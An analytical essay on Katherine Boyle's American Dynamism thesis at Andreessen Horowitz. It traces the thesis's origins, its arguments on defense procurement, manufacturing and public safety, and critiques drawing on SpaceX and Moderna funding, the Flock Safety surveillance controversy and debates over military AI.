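# The American Dynamism thesis: Katherine Boyle's case for technology in the national interest

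## Before 2022: where the idea came from

Since the early 2020s, Katherine Boyle and her colleagues at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have argued that startups in fields such as defense, aerospace, manufacturing and public safety can reverse American decline and earn large returns for their investors. They call this thesis American Dynamism, which is also the name of the firm's team that invests in such startups. Boyle gave the shortest definition in Acquired's podcast interview *Investing in American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* (2022): "companies that support the national interest." Some of these companies sell to the government, some compete with it, and others operate under heavy regulation.

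### Venture capital and the Pentagon as a customer

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. It gets its money back only when one of those companies is sold or lists on a stock exchange, often a decade later, and most of the investments fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty startups and nineteen return nothing. If the twentieth returns sixty times the investment, the fund still triples its money. Venture investors therefore care more about how large a startup could become than about how likely it is to survive. Companies that make physical things fit this model less easily, because they need more cash at the start and lose money for longer. On Acquired, Boyle gave the example of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose investors worried for about ten years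 that they might never see a return.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had earlier built the web browser company Netscape, founded their firm in 2009 with $300 million. It is usually called a16z, after the sixteen letters between the first and last letters of its name. By early 2026 it managed at least $90 billion. It raised $15 billion that January, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026), compared with $66.1 billion for all American venture firms in 2025. The second American Dynamism fund took $1.18 billion of the new money, about 8 percent, so the practice is a fairly small part of the firm. Deutscher's *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (2026) reported another raise in August.

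Many of the companies in the practice want to sell to the Pentagon, which buys slowly. Procurement is how a government decides what to buy and from whom. Prime contractors are the few large firms, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing, that hold most of the major weapons contracts. A program of record is a purchase with its own line in the Pentagon's budget over several years, which gives the supplier steady income. A Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) grant is a small federal award that can pay for a prototype but seldom leads to a large order.

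A startup that lives on SBIR grants will never return sixty times an investor's stake. To do that, it has to reach a program of record, and the established prime contractors already hold those programs. In *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, Tianyu Fang dates the decline in the number of contractors to 1993, when Defense Secretary Les Aspin told their executives that the industry had to consolidate. More than fifty large contractors have since become five.

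### From Cold War supplier to the Maven revolt

The technology industry of Northern California depended on military money in its early years. Fang, who researches the history of technology at Harvard, credits Stanford University and Fred Terman, its engineering dean and later provost, with a large part in the industry's growth. Stanford's income from government contracts and grants rose from under $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960. Varian Associates, which Stanford physicists helped start, made klystrons, the microwave tubes used in radar sets. Lockheed opened a missile and satellite business in Sunnyvale in 1956 and became the county's largest employer. When eight employees left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, the most advanced uses for their product were in satellites and missile guidance.

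Silicon Valley's distrust of the government built up over decades. Students at Berkeley and Stanford protested against the region's weapons work during the Vietnam War, and activists feared that computers built for military command would end up controlling citizens at home. Part of the counterculture embraced computers but rejected military work. The Homebrew Computer Club, which met from 1975 and included the future Apple founder Steve Wozniak, wanted small computers for personal use. In the 1990s programmers fought the Clinton administration over export controls on encryption and over the Clipper Chip, a device that would have given the government a back door into private communications. By the 2000s the big consumer internet companies treated military work as backward and low-status, at least in public.

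In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone images with AI. Some resigned, and Google did not renew the contract.

Andreessen and Horowitz tell this history in a16z's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a conversation with Boyle and her fellow partner David Ulevitch. They say everyone took the alliance between the Valley and the government for granted from the 1950s through the 1990s. Andreessen made a first sales call to the Pentagon for Netscape in 1994, and both founders held top secret clearances for years. In their account, serious hostility began in the 2000s and Maven later forced people to take sides. They describe the firm's defense investing as a return to the Valley's "original values."

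Much of this account agrees with Fang's history. The Cold War alliance was real, and Maven matters in both accounts. Andreessen also grants that Vietnam and Iraq gave people reasons for their distrust. But Fang's history shows little sign of an untroubled period up to 2000, since the encryption fights fall in the same decade as Netscape's Pentagon sales. Some smaller details are also wrong, in ways that exaggerate the early harmony or the later break. Horowitz credits Terman and Shockley with encouraging students to start companies in support of the country, but Fairchild's founders were called the "traitorous eight" because they had deserted Shockley. Andreessen says Stanford had to move its military research into the Stanford Research Institute in the 1970s, but the institute dates from 1946 and separated from the university in 1970.

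Silicon Valley never stopped selling to the military. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others started the data analysis company Palantir in 2003 with the war on terror in mind, and Intel and Oracle kept their defense business throughout. The change was mostly that consumer internet companies became less willing to be seen doing military work.

The two accounts differ most over money. Andreessen talks about a shared mission, while Fang points to subsidies and research grants that freed laboratories from commercial pressure. Susannah Glickman takes Fang's view further in the *New York Review of Books*. In Lawfare's summary of the article, from an interview with her, defense technology firms have long benefited from American industrial policy and are now undermining it. If she is right, Cold War Silicon Valley is an awkward precedent for a thesis that puts private founders in the lead, because public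 money funded so much of its development.

Andreessen and Horowitz also have an interest in how people remember this history. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appointed Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, a thirteen-member panel that advises the Pentagon's leadership on strategy and modernization. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, pointed out that the appointment is legal and that the firm has billions at stake in decisions the board helps to shape.

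### Boyle's route to Andreessen Horowitz

Boyle came to Silicon Valley from Washington. She studied government at Georgetown and worked at *The Washington Post* from 2010 to early 2014, as a general assignment reporter in the Style section. She did not cover technology, but she told Acquired that every story she wrote seemed to involve technology affecting some old institution. The newspaper was shrinking, and on Fridays colleagues wheeled cakes across the newsroom for people taking buyouts. Boyle was convinced she would lose her own job. An editor took her to lunch and told her she was young enough to do something new.

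Boyle concluded from the move that Washington has a culture of scarcity, because people there compete for power and only one person can hold the most of it, while Silicon Valley has a culture of abundance, because many companies can succeed at once. One of the hosts objected that the federal government has had a bigger budget and more staff in every decade since 1913. Boyle agreed that it had grown but said that power, unlike money, stays scarce. Her description seems fair for politicians and journalists, but it is less accurate for the agencies that buy things, which are the part of Washington her companies need.

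At Stanford's business school, Boyle became interested in the writings of Thiel, who had co-founded the venture firm Founders Fund as well as Palantir. She emailed him without an introduction, and he passed the message to Trae Stephens, an early Palantir employee who had just become a partner at Founders Fund. Boyle interned there in the summer of 2015, working on defense startups. In 2016 she joined General Catalyst, a venture firm based in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

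Stephens and several others founded Anduril, a maker of military technology, in 2017, and Boyle pressed General Catalyst to invest early. Julia Black reported in *The New York Times* in 2025 that Boyle's case for a $2 million stake in the seed round, the first money a startup normally raises, included a 16-page memo on just war theory. This tradition, rooted in Augustine and Aquinas, concerns when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Among other conditions, war must be a last resort, soldiers must spare civilians, and the harm must be in proportion to the aim.

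Investment memos normally deal with the market, the founders and the price. Boyle's sixteen pages on ethics, written a year before the Maven protest, suggest she expected the resistance to be as much moral as financial. Fortune (2024) reported her recalling at a conference that people had laughed her out of rooms when she asked whether companies were selling to the Pentagon. Besides Anduril, her early defense investments included Vannevar Labs, which StepStone Group's speaker biography, *Katherine Boyle*, lists among the companies she backed at their inception.

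Boyle also met her future employer through Anduril. She met Ulevitch in 2019, when their firms were competing to invest more in the company, and the firms later led a round jointly. General Catalyst made her a partner in 2020 and the next year put her in charge of a new line of investment in civic technology, which she ran from Miami. She left within months. Margaux MacColl reported in *The Information* that she left over a disagreement about Flock Safety, a maker of license-plate-reading cameras that General Catalyst was unwilling to invest in.

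Ulevitch (2021), in *Katherine Boyle*, announced Boyle's hiring on October 1, 2021, and wrote that the best founders kept asking whether the firm knew her. Ulevitch also wrote that several people at the firm had for years been sharpening their focus on categories that promote "American dynamism." These included defense, national security and public safety, along with housing, education and healthcare, the "slow sectors" where costs to consumers were rising fastest. Horowitz remembers the origin a little differently, saying in the a16z conversation that he and Andreessen had the general conviction but no plan, and that Boyle proposed both the name and the practice while Ulevitch was recruiting her. The two accounts are compatible, and they suggest that Boyle came up with the name but that the firm's interest in these sectors partly predated her.

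### Three texts behind the thesis

Boyle published a first version of the idea in 2018, in an article for her old newspaper. As she summarized it to Acquired, Silicon Valley was already doing much of the government's work and preferred that nobody notice. Her examples were SpaceX and Palantir, which served NASA and the intelligence agencies, and Uber and Lyft, which were changing how people got around American cities. She expected more of this because, in her view, the people who write the best software no longer go into government, yet government still likes to build its own tools. An official who summons an Uber in seconds may therefore wait half an hour for an office computer to start.

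The examples differ, though, in whether the government asked for the service. NASA decides what it wants from SpaceX and pays for it, but no transit agency ordered Uber, and a city that disliked the results had to fight the company afterwards. Boyle's later definition of the national interest covers both cases, which makes the thesis broad but also makes it hard to say what it excludes.

The second text supplied a diagnosis of decline. Thiel had complained for years that people were promised flying cars and got 140 characters, the old length limit of a Twitter post. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that American science and technology had been largely stagnant since the 1970s, with computing as the great exception. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at *The New York Times*, extended this stagnation thesis to a whole civilization in *The Decadent Society*, which appeared in early 2020.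 By decadence Douthat means the condition of a rich society that has stopped going anywhere, and he finds four signs of it:

- **Stagnation:** growth slows and few inventions change daily life.
- **Sterility:** people have too few children to replace themselves.
- **Sclerosis:** political institutions can no longer carry out large reforms.
- **Repetition:** the culture recycles its old films, styles and arguments.

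Douthat argues that these signs reinforce one another. An aging population takes fewer risks, for instance, and slow growth turns politics into a fight over who gets what share. He also thinks such a society can last a long time, because it is comfortable and its rivals have troubles of their own. His account is an odd precursor to a venture capitalist's thesis, since he counts parts of Silicon Valley among the symptoms. His examples include Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, and Uber, which was then losing billions. In both he sees investors chasing growth that the real economy had failed to provide. Boyle answered him directly in her founding essay of 2022.

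*It's Time to Build* (Andreessen, 2020), published two months after Douthat's book, is the pandemic essay that Boyle credits with starting the practice. It begins with shortages of tests, ventilators and masks, and with New York City's appeal for rain ponchos to use as medical gowns. Andreessen argued that masks are not hard to make, so a lack of technical skill could not explain the failure. He saw the same failure in housing, universities, factories and transport. He also ruled out a lack of money, since Congress had just passed a $2 trillion rescue package in two weeks. He instead blamed inertia, a lack of desire, and regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the rules to keep newcomers out.

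Andreessen's economic argument is that goods a country builds in huge quantities, such as computers and televisions, get cheaper, while the housing, schooling and hospital care that a family needs for the American dream get more expensive. Ulevitch's "slow sectors" are the same three. In the essay, Andreessen asks the political right to stop protecting oligopolies. He does not insist that private companies do the building, and he challenges the left to prove that the public sector can build better.

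Reactions split at once. The technology writer John Gruber found the essay inspiring, quoted its challenge to the left with approval, and was baffled that anyone thought it controversial (Gruber, 2020). Kane (2020), in *People are dying, Marc. Stick your flying cars up your ass*, saw a "technofascist mindset" that despised workers and denied capitalism's part in the disaster. Kane was abusive but had identified a weakness in the essay. Andreessen dismisses in one sentence the question of whether capitalism is to blame, and when he writes "we chose not to build", he never says who chose. A homeowner who blocks an apartment building and a hospital that keeps no spare masks have quite different incentives, and wanting things more would not obviously change what either does.

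Boyle told Acquired that the practice "certainly starts with" Andreessen's essay. That is plausible for housing, education and manufacturing, but less so for defense. Andreessen never proposes building weapons, and he mentions war only as proof that the country has money to spend. Boyle had already been investing in defense startups for three years when the essay appeared.

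## 2022: the founding essay and its argument

Boyle (2022) set out the thesis in *Building American Dynamism* on January 14, 2022, three and a half months after Andreessen Horowitz announced her hiring. She begins with Douthat's book, which she thinks is half right. She writes that American institutions have failed, most visibly in the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and that schools and the medical establishment lost much of the public's trust during the pandemic. But she denies that technology has stagnated. The six most valuable American companies were all technology companies, whereas none of the top six had been in 1996. In her account, Moderna's vaccine and the steady service of Amazon, Zoom and Netflix made up for what government failed to do in 2020.

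Boyle calls government the last holdout from the software revolution and blames regulatory capture, special interests and bad incentives. Startups had begun to do some of the government's work anyway. She adds the private rocket companies and Ryan Petersen, founder of the freight company Flexport, to the examples in her 2018 article. Petersen toured the jammed Port of Long Beach by boat in late 2021 and tweeted remedies.

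Boyle thought the time was right partly because investors had plenty of capital. She trusts them to take risks and check results better than officials, whose pay does not depend on success. Young people who would once have gone into public service were joining startups. The government was changing as a customer too, since officials with good software at home were tired of 20-year-old programs at work, and the Pentagon had realized in the early 2010s that it needed the technology industry. She concludes that technologists building companies in the national interest are "the only way" to reverse stagnation and begin a national renewal.

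### What qualifies, and what Boyle would not call it

a16z launched the practice with a list of nine sectors: aerospace, defense, education, housing, transportation, public safety, supply chain, industrials and manufacturing. Healthcare, one of Ulevitch's "slow sectors" three months earlier, was missing, although the firm said the list was not complete. The first portfolio companies included Anduril, Flock Safety, the drone companies Shield AI and Skydio, and Samsara, which sells sensors and software to trucking and industrial firms.

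In the essay, Boyle says these businesses are all so heavily regulated that the government is a customer, a competitor or both. Later in 2022, she described the category more loosely in *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*, an email interview with the economics writer Noah Smith for his newsletter, Noahpinion. There she also included companies that help government meet its goals because they "touch everyone in America."

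Emma Green illustrated the boundary in *The New Yorker* in 2025. The practice invests in SpaceX, which has large contracts with NASA and the Pentagon, but it would not invest in Tesla, which mostly sells cars to consumers. So the working test depends more on a company's customers and regulators than on how much good the company does the country. Boyle herself seems to think well of Tesla. In April 2022 she complained about people who attack the leaders of the "electrification revolution" for their Twitter memes. Tesla would arguably pass her looser test.

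Boyle also took care to distinguish the thesis from three existing labels. She uses "govtech" to mean companies that sell to government and make its bureaucracy slightly more efficient, which she considers too small an ambition. ESG is investing by environmental, social and governance criteria. She told Smith that it came from a 2005 United Nations meeting with banks and that ten people would define it in ten ways. Impact investing accepts different returns for the sake of a social goal and so needs a different pool of investors.

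Boyle's complaint that ten people would define ESG ten ways is a bit awkward, because the same is probably true of the national interest. Her contrast with impact investing is more substantial. She promises the pension funds and endowments backing her firm that they will not have to give up any return, and anyone can eventually check that promise against the fund's results.

### One trillion dollars and six trillion

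Boyle argues that venture investors allocate money better than Washington does. Over two decades, she writes, roughly $1 trillion went to American venture-backed companies, while $6 trillion went to the war on terror and "failed nation-building in ..." She attributes the difference in outcomes to incentives.

Boyle's figures changed between January and April. Her January essay put the cost of Afghanistan at $2 trillion. By April she was attributing the whole $6 trillion to nation-building and writing that the war money was "more than three times" the venture money, which would make the venture money nearly $2 trillion.

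Even with better figures, the comparison would still be flawed. Venture capital buys shares that can later be priced, while war spending pays for soldiers, fuel and bases, and nobody expects to sell the result. Venture investors also choose problems they think a company can solve and drop the ones that go badly. No venture firm tried to build an Afghan state, so the comparison doesn't show whether better incentives would have helped. One can fairly conclude that the government spent an enormous amount and got little for it, but that is at least as much a reason to avoid such wars, or to spend public money on something else, as to prefer venture capital.

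A proper test would estimate the cost of one product under two ways of working, and NASA did roughly this for Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. In *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011), analysts used the agency's standard cost model. They first estimated that developing the rocket would cost $3.98 billion in NASA's traditional way and $1.70 billion in a more commercial way. They then visited SpaceX, corrected their inputs and compared two kinds of contract. The new estimates were $1.38 billion under a cost-plus contract, which reimburses a company's expenses and adds a fee, and $443 million under a fixed-price contract.

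Part of that gap exists because the fixed-price figure excludes the contractor's fee, program support and contingency. Without those items, the cost-plus figure falls to about $900 million, which is twice the fixed price rather than three times. The analysts also assumed an efficient team, lean management and stable requirements in the fixed-price case, so part of the estimated saving came from their assumptions. Still, SpaceX's actual costs were significantly below the first estimates. The company credited its small workforce and making things in-house, as it estimated that every dollar it sent to a subcontractor ended up costing three to five dollars. The SpaceX case is much better evidence for Boyle's argument than the $6 trillion figure.

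### Who paid for the private successes

Boyle's rebuttal of the stagnation thesis depends heavily on SpaceX and Moderna. Cowen had exempted computing from the start, so he would roughly expect the success of Amazon, Zoom and Netflix. Cheap rockets and a new kind of vaccine are harder for him to explain, but they are also harder for Boyle to present as private achievements.

According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013), NASA agreed in 2006 to pay SpaceX $278 million to develop a cargo spacecraft and rocket, and later raised the amount to $396 million. In December 2008 it added a $1.6 billion contract for twelve deliveries to the International Space Station, nearly four years before the first of them flew. NASA had paid the company $858 million by the end of the 2012 fiscal year. Private investors also took risks, since SpaceX covered more than half of the development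 costs and paid for the first flight of the combined rocket and capsule.

Boyle is wrong to write that private investment drove the industry forward "at a time when government ignored its potential." Congress directed NASA in 2005 to foster commercial spaceflight. NASA then behaved rather like a good venture investor, paying companies only as they reached agreed milestones. When Rocketplane Kistler missed its targets, NASA dropped it after spending $32.1 million.

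SpaceX and the federal government now depend on each other. Phillips (2026), in *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam*, reported from the company's stock market filing that about a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from federal agencies. That year SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 larger national security launches and every American mission to the space station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

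Public money mattered even more for the vaccine. Moderna announced in August 2020 that a federal health agency was contributing $955 million to the research and reimbursing all allowable costs of the program. The government was also providing up to $1.525 billion for supply, under a U.S. Army Contracting Command contract for up to 500 million doses. Government scientists had helped develop the vaccine, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS purchases 100 million additional doses of Moderna COVID-19 vaccine candidate*.

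Public Citizen's *Key Facts Senators Need to Know Before the Moderna Hearing* gives a total of more than $12 billion, including purchases. Public Citizen is an advocacy group, but the official contracts alone show that Moderna did not step in where the state had failed, because the state was its partner, main funder and customer.

### Does "only way" follow?

If Boyle is right that institutions are failing, that technology is thriving, and that money and talent are moving to startups, then startups can probably help. To establish that only startups can bring renewal, she would also have to show that government cannot rebuild its own workforce and that large established companies cannot do the job, and she argues neither point. Her remark that shifts in procurement are already speeding up purchases counts against her, because if startups need officials to buy differently, renewal depends partly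 on reform inside government.

Near the end of the essay, Boyle narrows the claim to say that startups are the only "immediate" way. This is probably her best reply, because rebuilding a civil service takes decades, while a founder with investors can start this year. She could add that public funding doesn't undermine her argument, since she expects government to be a customer and cares mainly about who does the building. SpaceX fits this narrower claim well.

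It is a more modest thesis, however, because it needs a competent public buyer, the kind of institution she says has failed. "Immediate" is also too strong, since SpaceX was nearly three years behind schedule early in its cargo program.

### Procurement

In the interview, Smith suggested that the Pentagon could reduce waste through more competition and fewer huge contracts for Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. Boyle agreed about competition but said startups already supplied plenty of it. She thought the problem was that procurement officers had no reason to choose startups.

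She traced this to the mergers after the Cold War. By 1996, about half of the companies in the industry had merged or gone out of business, and another 17,000 left the industry or were bought between 2001 and 2015. She said the surviving prime contractors spend little on research and would rather buy companies that already have contracts than companies with good technology.

The Pentagon gives small sums to many startups. Boyle said its leaders like to boast of having invested in 2,500 technology companies through SBIR grants, which she called "little door prizes," and that she could not think of 25 that would grow into major defense companies. She wanted the Pentagon to pick a few winners and give them production contracts and programs of record, and she warned that private money would go elsewhere if this did not happen within 18 months.

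Like the Pentagon, venture firms spread small bets widely, but they then put much more money into the few companies that do well, which the Pentagon seldom does. Boyle's plausible explanation is that an officer who bets on a startup gets no promotion if it succeeds, whereas an investor gets a share of the profits.

Smith then asked whether venture capitalists should band together and lobby Congress. Boyle rejected the word "lobby" and said her side wanted to "educate and demystify," because the law already requires the Pentagon to prefer commercial technology and the remaining obstacle is culture. This is hard to reconcile with what she had just told him. Promotion rules are incentives, not culture, and she had said that the members of Congress who appropriate the money have the real say. Most of those members would consider it lobbying if she explained to them why they should buy from companies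 like the ones she funds.

### Manufacturing

Boyle gave Smith an unusual explanation of why American manufacturing had become uncompetitive. For thirty years, she said, both parties had encouraged young people to borrow cheaply from the government for a four-year degree, and college became the mark of status. People who might have become machinists took sociology degrees instead, and factories ran short of workers. She also blamed offshoring, private equity firms that cut staff, and a technology industry that was busy with other things. Her remedy was companies like Hadrian, a recent investment, which builds automated machine shops for aerospace and defense. She hoped it would make machining well paid and "cool."

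Smith thinks American factories can compete only through automation and so will never again employ much of the middle class, and he asked Boyle whether she agreed. She replied that automation creates more jobs, as the printing press and the automobile did, then turned to the cost of living. Her grandfather left school after eighth grade and drove a truck in northern Florida. She said some truckers now start on six-figure salaries but in much of the country still cannot afford a house near decent schools and basic healthcare. She accepted that manufacturing jobs would look different when they came back, but denied that automation was the reason.

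That leaves Smith's question mostly unanswered. Her two historical examples concern the economy as a whole, but new technology can add jobs across an economy while factories employ fewer people. The point about status may be true, but it does not explain why a company would move production to a country with lower wages.

One reader objected in a comment below the interview that venture capitalists do not work with their hands and that capitalists had profited from moving the factories abroad. Boyle had already conceded part of this by listing private equity and the technology industry's absence among the causes.

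### Flock Safety and the public safety case

Boyle's main example in public safety was Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Its license-plate cameras feed a database that police can search to see where a car has been. Boyle told Smith that a decade of venture investment had made cheap solar and battery-powered cameras possible, and that cities short of officers could now use them against crimes involving vehicles. She gave no crime figures. The company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, calls the cameras an essential crime-fighting tool, according to TechRadar's *‘We shouldn’t pause progress’*.

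Flock has over 100,000 cameras. Each one records little more than an officer on a street corner would see, but every camera added to the network makes it more useful to the police and more intrusive for everyone else. In May 2025, the authorities in one Texas county searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death.

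Constantin (2026) reported in *Flock CEO* that dozens of officers have faced arrest, dismissal or forced resignation for abusing the database, many of them for stalking.

Federal judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search Flock camera data. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, described two rulings from that fall. In October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a search that a deputy had made for no apparent reason except a car's California plate. The search returned more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month, and Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance." In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive. He thought that the cameras provide snapshots of cars on public roads, where drivers can expect no privacy, and that a court should not speculate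 about what Flock may later become. Roughly two sightings a day does fit his description of snapshots, but it was enough to follow the driver in Hill's case across state lines.

Flock has responded with both concessions and defiance. In August 2026 it cut data retention from 30 days to seven and added controls against misuse (McGreevy, 2026, *Flock Safety instituting new privacy measures in response to backlash*). Langley apologized for the abuses the same day (CBS News, *Flock CEO apologizes for cases where surveillance technology was abused*). In October he said that Flock would drop any customer that knowingly broke the law but had not yet dropped one, and he blamed part of the backlash on misinformation. The company expects a higher court to overturn Hill's ruling. Keeping data for only a week would largely address Hill's concern about a month-long record, but it would do much less to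 prevent stalking, since a stalker mostly needs recent locations.

Many local governments have ended their contracts with Flock Safety without waiting for the courts. A campaign group counts just over 200 cities and counties that have done so since 2021, more than 90 of them in August 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*). After Texas froze state funding, at least 900 Flock cameras were unplugged there (Runnels, 2026, *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas*). Florida revoked every permit for plate readers on state highways (Constantin, 2026, *Florida orders Flock cameras off its state highways*). On the left, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban plate readers (TechSpot, *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*).

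Most of the network is still running, and the 900 cameras in Texas are less than 1 percent of it. But Flock poses a problem for Boyle's thesis. It easily passes her test because it sells to the government, yet the cities that canceled are also part of the government, and they decided the product was against their interest.

### From an investment thesis to a cultural one

Boyle's essay *The Case for American Seriousness* took the argument beyond investing. It appeared in April 2022 in Common Sense, the journalist Bari Weiss's newsletter. By seriousness she means capability combined with will, a formula she borrows from H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, who used it to define military deterrence. She sees seriousness in founders who believe that God or the universe has given them a task nobody else can do. She argues that America has kept its capability but its institutions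 have lost their will.

Most of the essay lists things Boyle finds unserious, including two years of closed schools, an elderly Congress, San Francisco's open drug market, asking dictators for oil, and a highly educated generation that cannot afford a starter home. She says building is a political philosophy that is "neither red nor blue." Her demand for middle-class housing might appeal to either party, and she mocks George W. Bush's "Mission Accomplished." But many of her examples were complaints conservatives were already making in 2022.

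In January, Boyle blamed incentives for the difference between venture capital and government, but in her April essay she blames a lack of will, much as Andreessen had blamed a lack of desire in 2020. These explanations call for different remedies. If procurement officers avoid startups because nobody promotes them for taking the risk, changing the promotion rules could help, but appealing to their courage will probably achieve little.

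Boyle told Smith that she had never had a harder time defining a word than "seriousness." The main criticism she received was that seriousness left no room for play, frivolity and other things that make people human. She sympathized, but replied that the opposite of seriousness is irony, not humor. Quoting the novelist David Foster Wallace, she described an ironic culture in the media and universities that treats anyone who tries to build something noble as naive or self-interested. There is some truth in this, but it makes it harder to point out that Boyle's firm profits if the country adopts her view, which a reader can fairly do without being a cynic.

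Boyle dated the cultural change to about 1973, when the United States ended the draft and, in her view, began to put the self above the community. Her most hopeful answer was the startup, where every employee owns part of a shared mission. She valued the draft because it brought Americans of all classes together, and a startup is a strange substitute for that because it chooses whom it hires.

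## 2022 to 2026: war, China and the turn to defense

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, six weeks after Boyle published her founding essay. Acquisition Talk's *DoD, Silicon Valley, and American Dynamism with Katherine Boyle* (2022) quotes her December 2021 tweet warning that the Pentagon had "at most, two years before founders walk away and private capital dries up." She posted it just before the Reagan National Defense Forum, a large annual conference, where many startup executives agreed with her, according to Breaking Defense (2021). Joe Lonsdale, a founder of Palantir who runs the venture firm 8VC, told a panel that people were watching to see whether anyone could make big money in defense, and that "so far, we haven't seen big wins."

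Boyle has since said that the invasion changed everything. Fortune reported that she told a 2024 conference it had changed how young people think about the Pentagon's work and about deterrence, preventing an attack by convincing the enemy that it would lose more than it gained. This is plausible, because engineers who distrusted the military often had Vietnam and Iraq in mind, whereas Ukraine was defending itself against an invader, partly with cheap drones and commercial software. The war also gave startups a place to test their products. Private money and donations sometimes paid for this, Fang notes, so companies did not always have to wait for the Pentagon.

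### The 2023 speech

In November 2023, five weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, Boyle spoke to a summit of defense investors in Washington. Bari Weiss's newsletter, by then renamed The Free Press, published the speech as "How to Win the Fight for America." Most of the speech is a list of more than a dozen ways to defeat the United States "without firing a single shot."

Three of them concern China directly. Boyle said that TikTok gives adversaries access to "the anxious minds of teenagers," that an adversary which still remembers the Opium Wars manufactures fentanyl for the cartels to deliver, and that Americans invest billions in the Chinese Communist Party's technology sector and pretend this is ordinary business. The fentanyl charge is simplified, because Chinese firms mostly supply the ingredients and Mexican cartels make the drug. The 100,000 deaths a year she mentioned are roughly the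 total for overdoses of all drugs.

The other items, mostly domestic, include suspicion of builders, old companies that crush new ones, crime in the big cities, the decline of religion and patriotism, and universities that she thought were closer to Hamas's propaganda than to the country's interests. Weapons startups can do very little about most of these. Boyle seems to accept this, since she says that if America loses, it will be through self-doubt, not an inability to build missiles and drone swarms. She is mainly worried about will, as she was in her essay on seriousness.

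Boyle also claimed more broadly that technology is the "backbone" of order and civilization. In her account, defense technology is only a means to dynamism, by which she means growth, movement and opportunity. But she also lists TikTok, which is technology too, as a weapon. She needs a narrower claim, that technology upholds order when the right country controls it. That is techno-nationalism, the view that a country's technological strength is a matter of national security and rivalry between states.

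### The moral case for weapons

Boyle makes two moral arguments for weapons, that strong ones deter attacks and that precise ones do less harm to civilians. These arguments correspond to the two halves of the just war tradition, the subject of her memo on Anduril. Supporters of military AI often add that better weapons would make wars shorter. Horowitz makes a more personal argument in the a16z conversation, where he recalls friends who joined the military and asks how refusing them the best and safest equipment could be a moral position.

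More precise weapons probably reduce the harm from a given strike, but they may also make leaders more willing to order strikes, so the total harm could rise or fall. It is even harder to check whether deterrence works, because when it succeeds there is no war to observe.

The hope for short, clean wars has less support. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who has written two books on military AI, told 80,000 Hours that people will probably have to suffer and die before a war can end politically, because machines destroying other machines may not persuade either side to stop. He also worries about a "flash war," in which automated systems escalate faster than humans can step in, much as trading programs have crashed stock markets within minutes. The war in Ukraine supports his first point. Boyle said in late 2025 that drone warfare had been going on in the trenches there for three years, and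 concluded that America needs huge numbers of cheap, expendable drones. That makes sense for deterrence, but the war she describes is a long war of attrition.

Two other objections concern the people who build the weapons. Schwarz, in *When War Becomes a Tech Product*, argues that building weapons on venture capital's logic treats war as a beta test and failure as progress. A mistaken airstrike cannot be fixed later the way an unfinished consumer product can. *Defense Tech Shouldn't Be Sexy* (2023), published by Every and written from inside the technology industry, accepts that weapons are necessary but objects to the hype. It responds to Anduril's purchase of a line of autonomous aircraft, which it compares to a flying Roomba with missiles instead of a vacuum.

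Boyle's colleagues reply that American weapons reflect American values. In *No Man Left Behind*, Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026) point out that the United States went further to recover the crew of an F-15 shot down over Iran than any narrow calculation would justify. They say this commitment shapes what American engineers design. This is a good example of how the country treats its own soldiers, but the objections are mostly about civilians and escalation.

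Ulevitch thinks companies should not try to settle these questions. Anthropic, the AI company led by Dario Amodei, fought with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on how the military could use its models. Ulevitch told Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, that he could not imagine putting himself in that position. One democratic argument for his view is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But his view also makes the moral case for a weapon depend on whoever holds office, and a company cannot promise fewer civilian deaths if it leaves every decision about use to its customer.

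### From drones to mines

China was part of Boyle's argument before the invasion. In January 2022 she told Acquisition Talk that the Pentagon would have to pick winners because China always does. She suggested giving five companies a $20 million production contract each instead of dividing $100 million among a thousand. Private investors would then add more money because they could see the Pentagon wanted the product.

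The war gave Boyle a more specific worry about drone production. A drone costing a thousand dollars can destroy a system worth hundreds of millions, so the side that can make more drones has an advantage. In the a16z conversation, she pointed out that Chinese suppliers had sold parts to both Russia and Ukraine, which gave China's factories three years of wartime practice that American factories did not get.

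Ulevitch traces the supply chain back from Anduril's products, which need motors that come from China. Making those motors in America requires minerals, and therefore mines. Batteries also require minerals, and all of this production needs electricity, which must be generated, transmitted and stored. He calls working backward this way "shifting left," an engineering phrase for moving to an earlier stage of a process. The practice has accordingly invested in nuclear power companies, including Radiant and X-energy.

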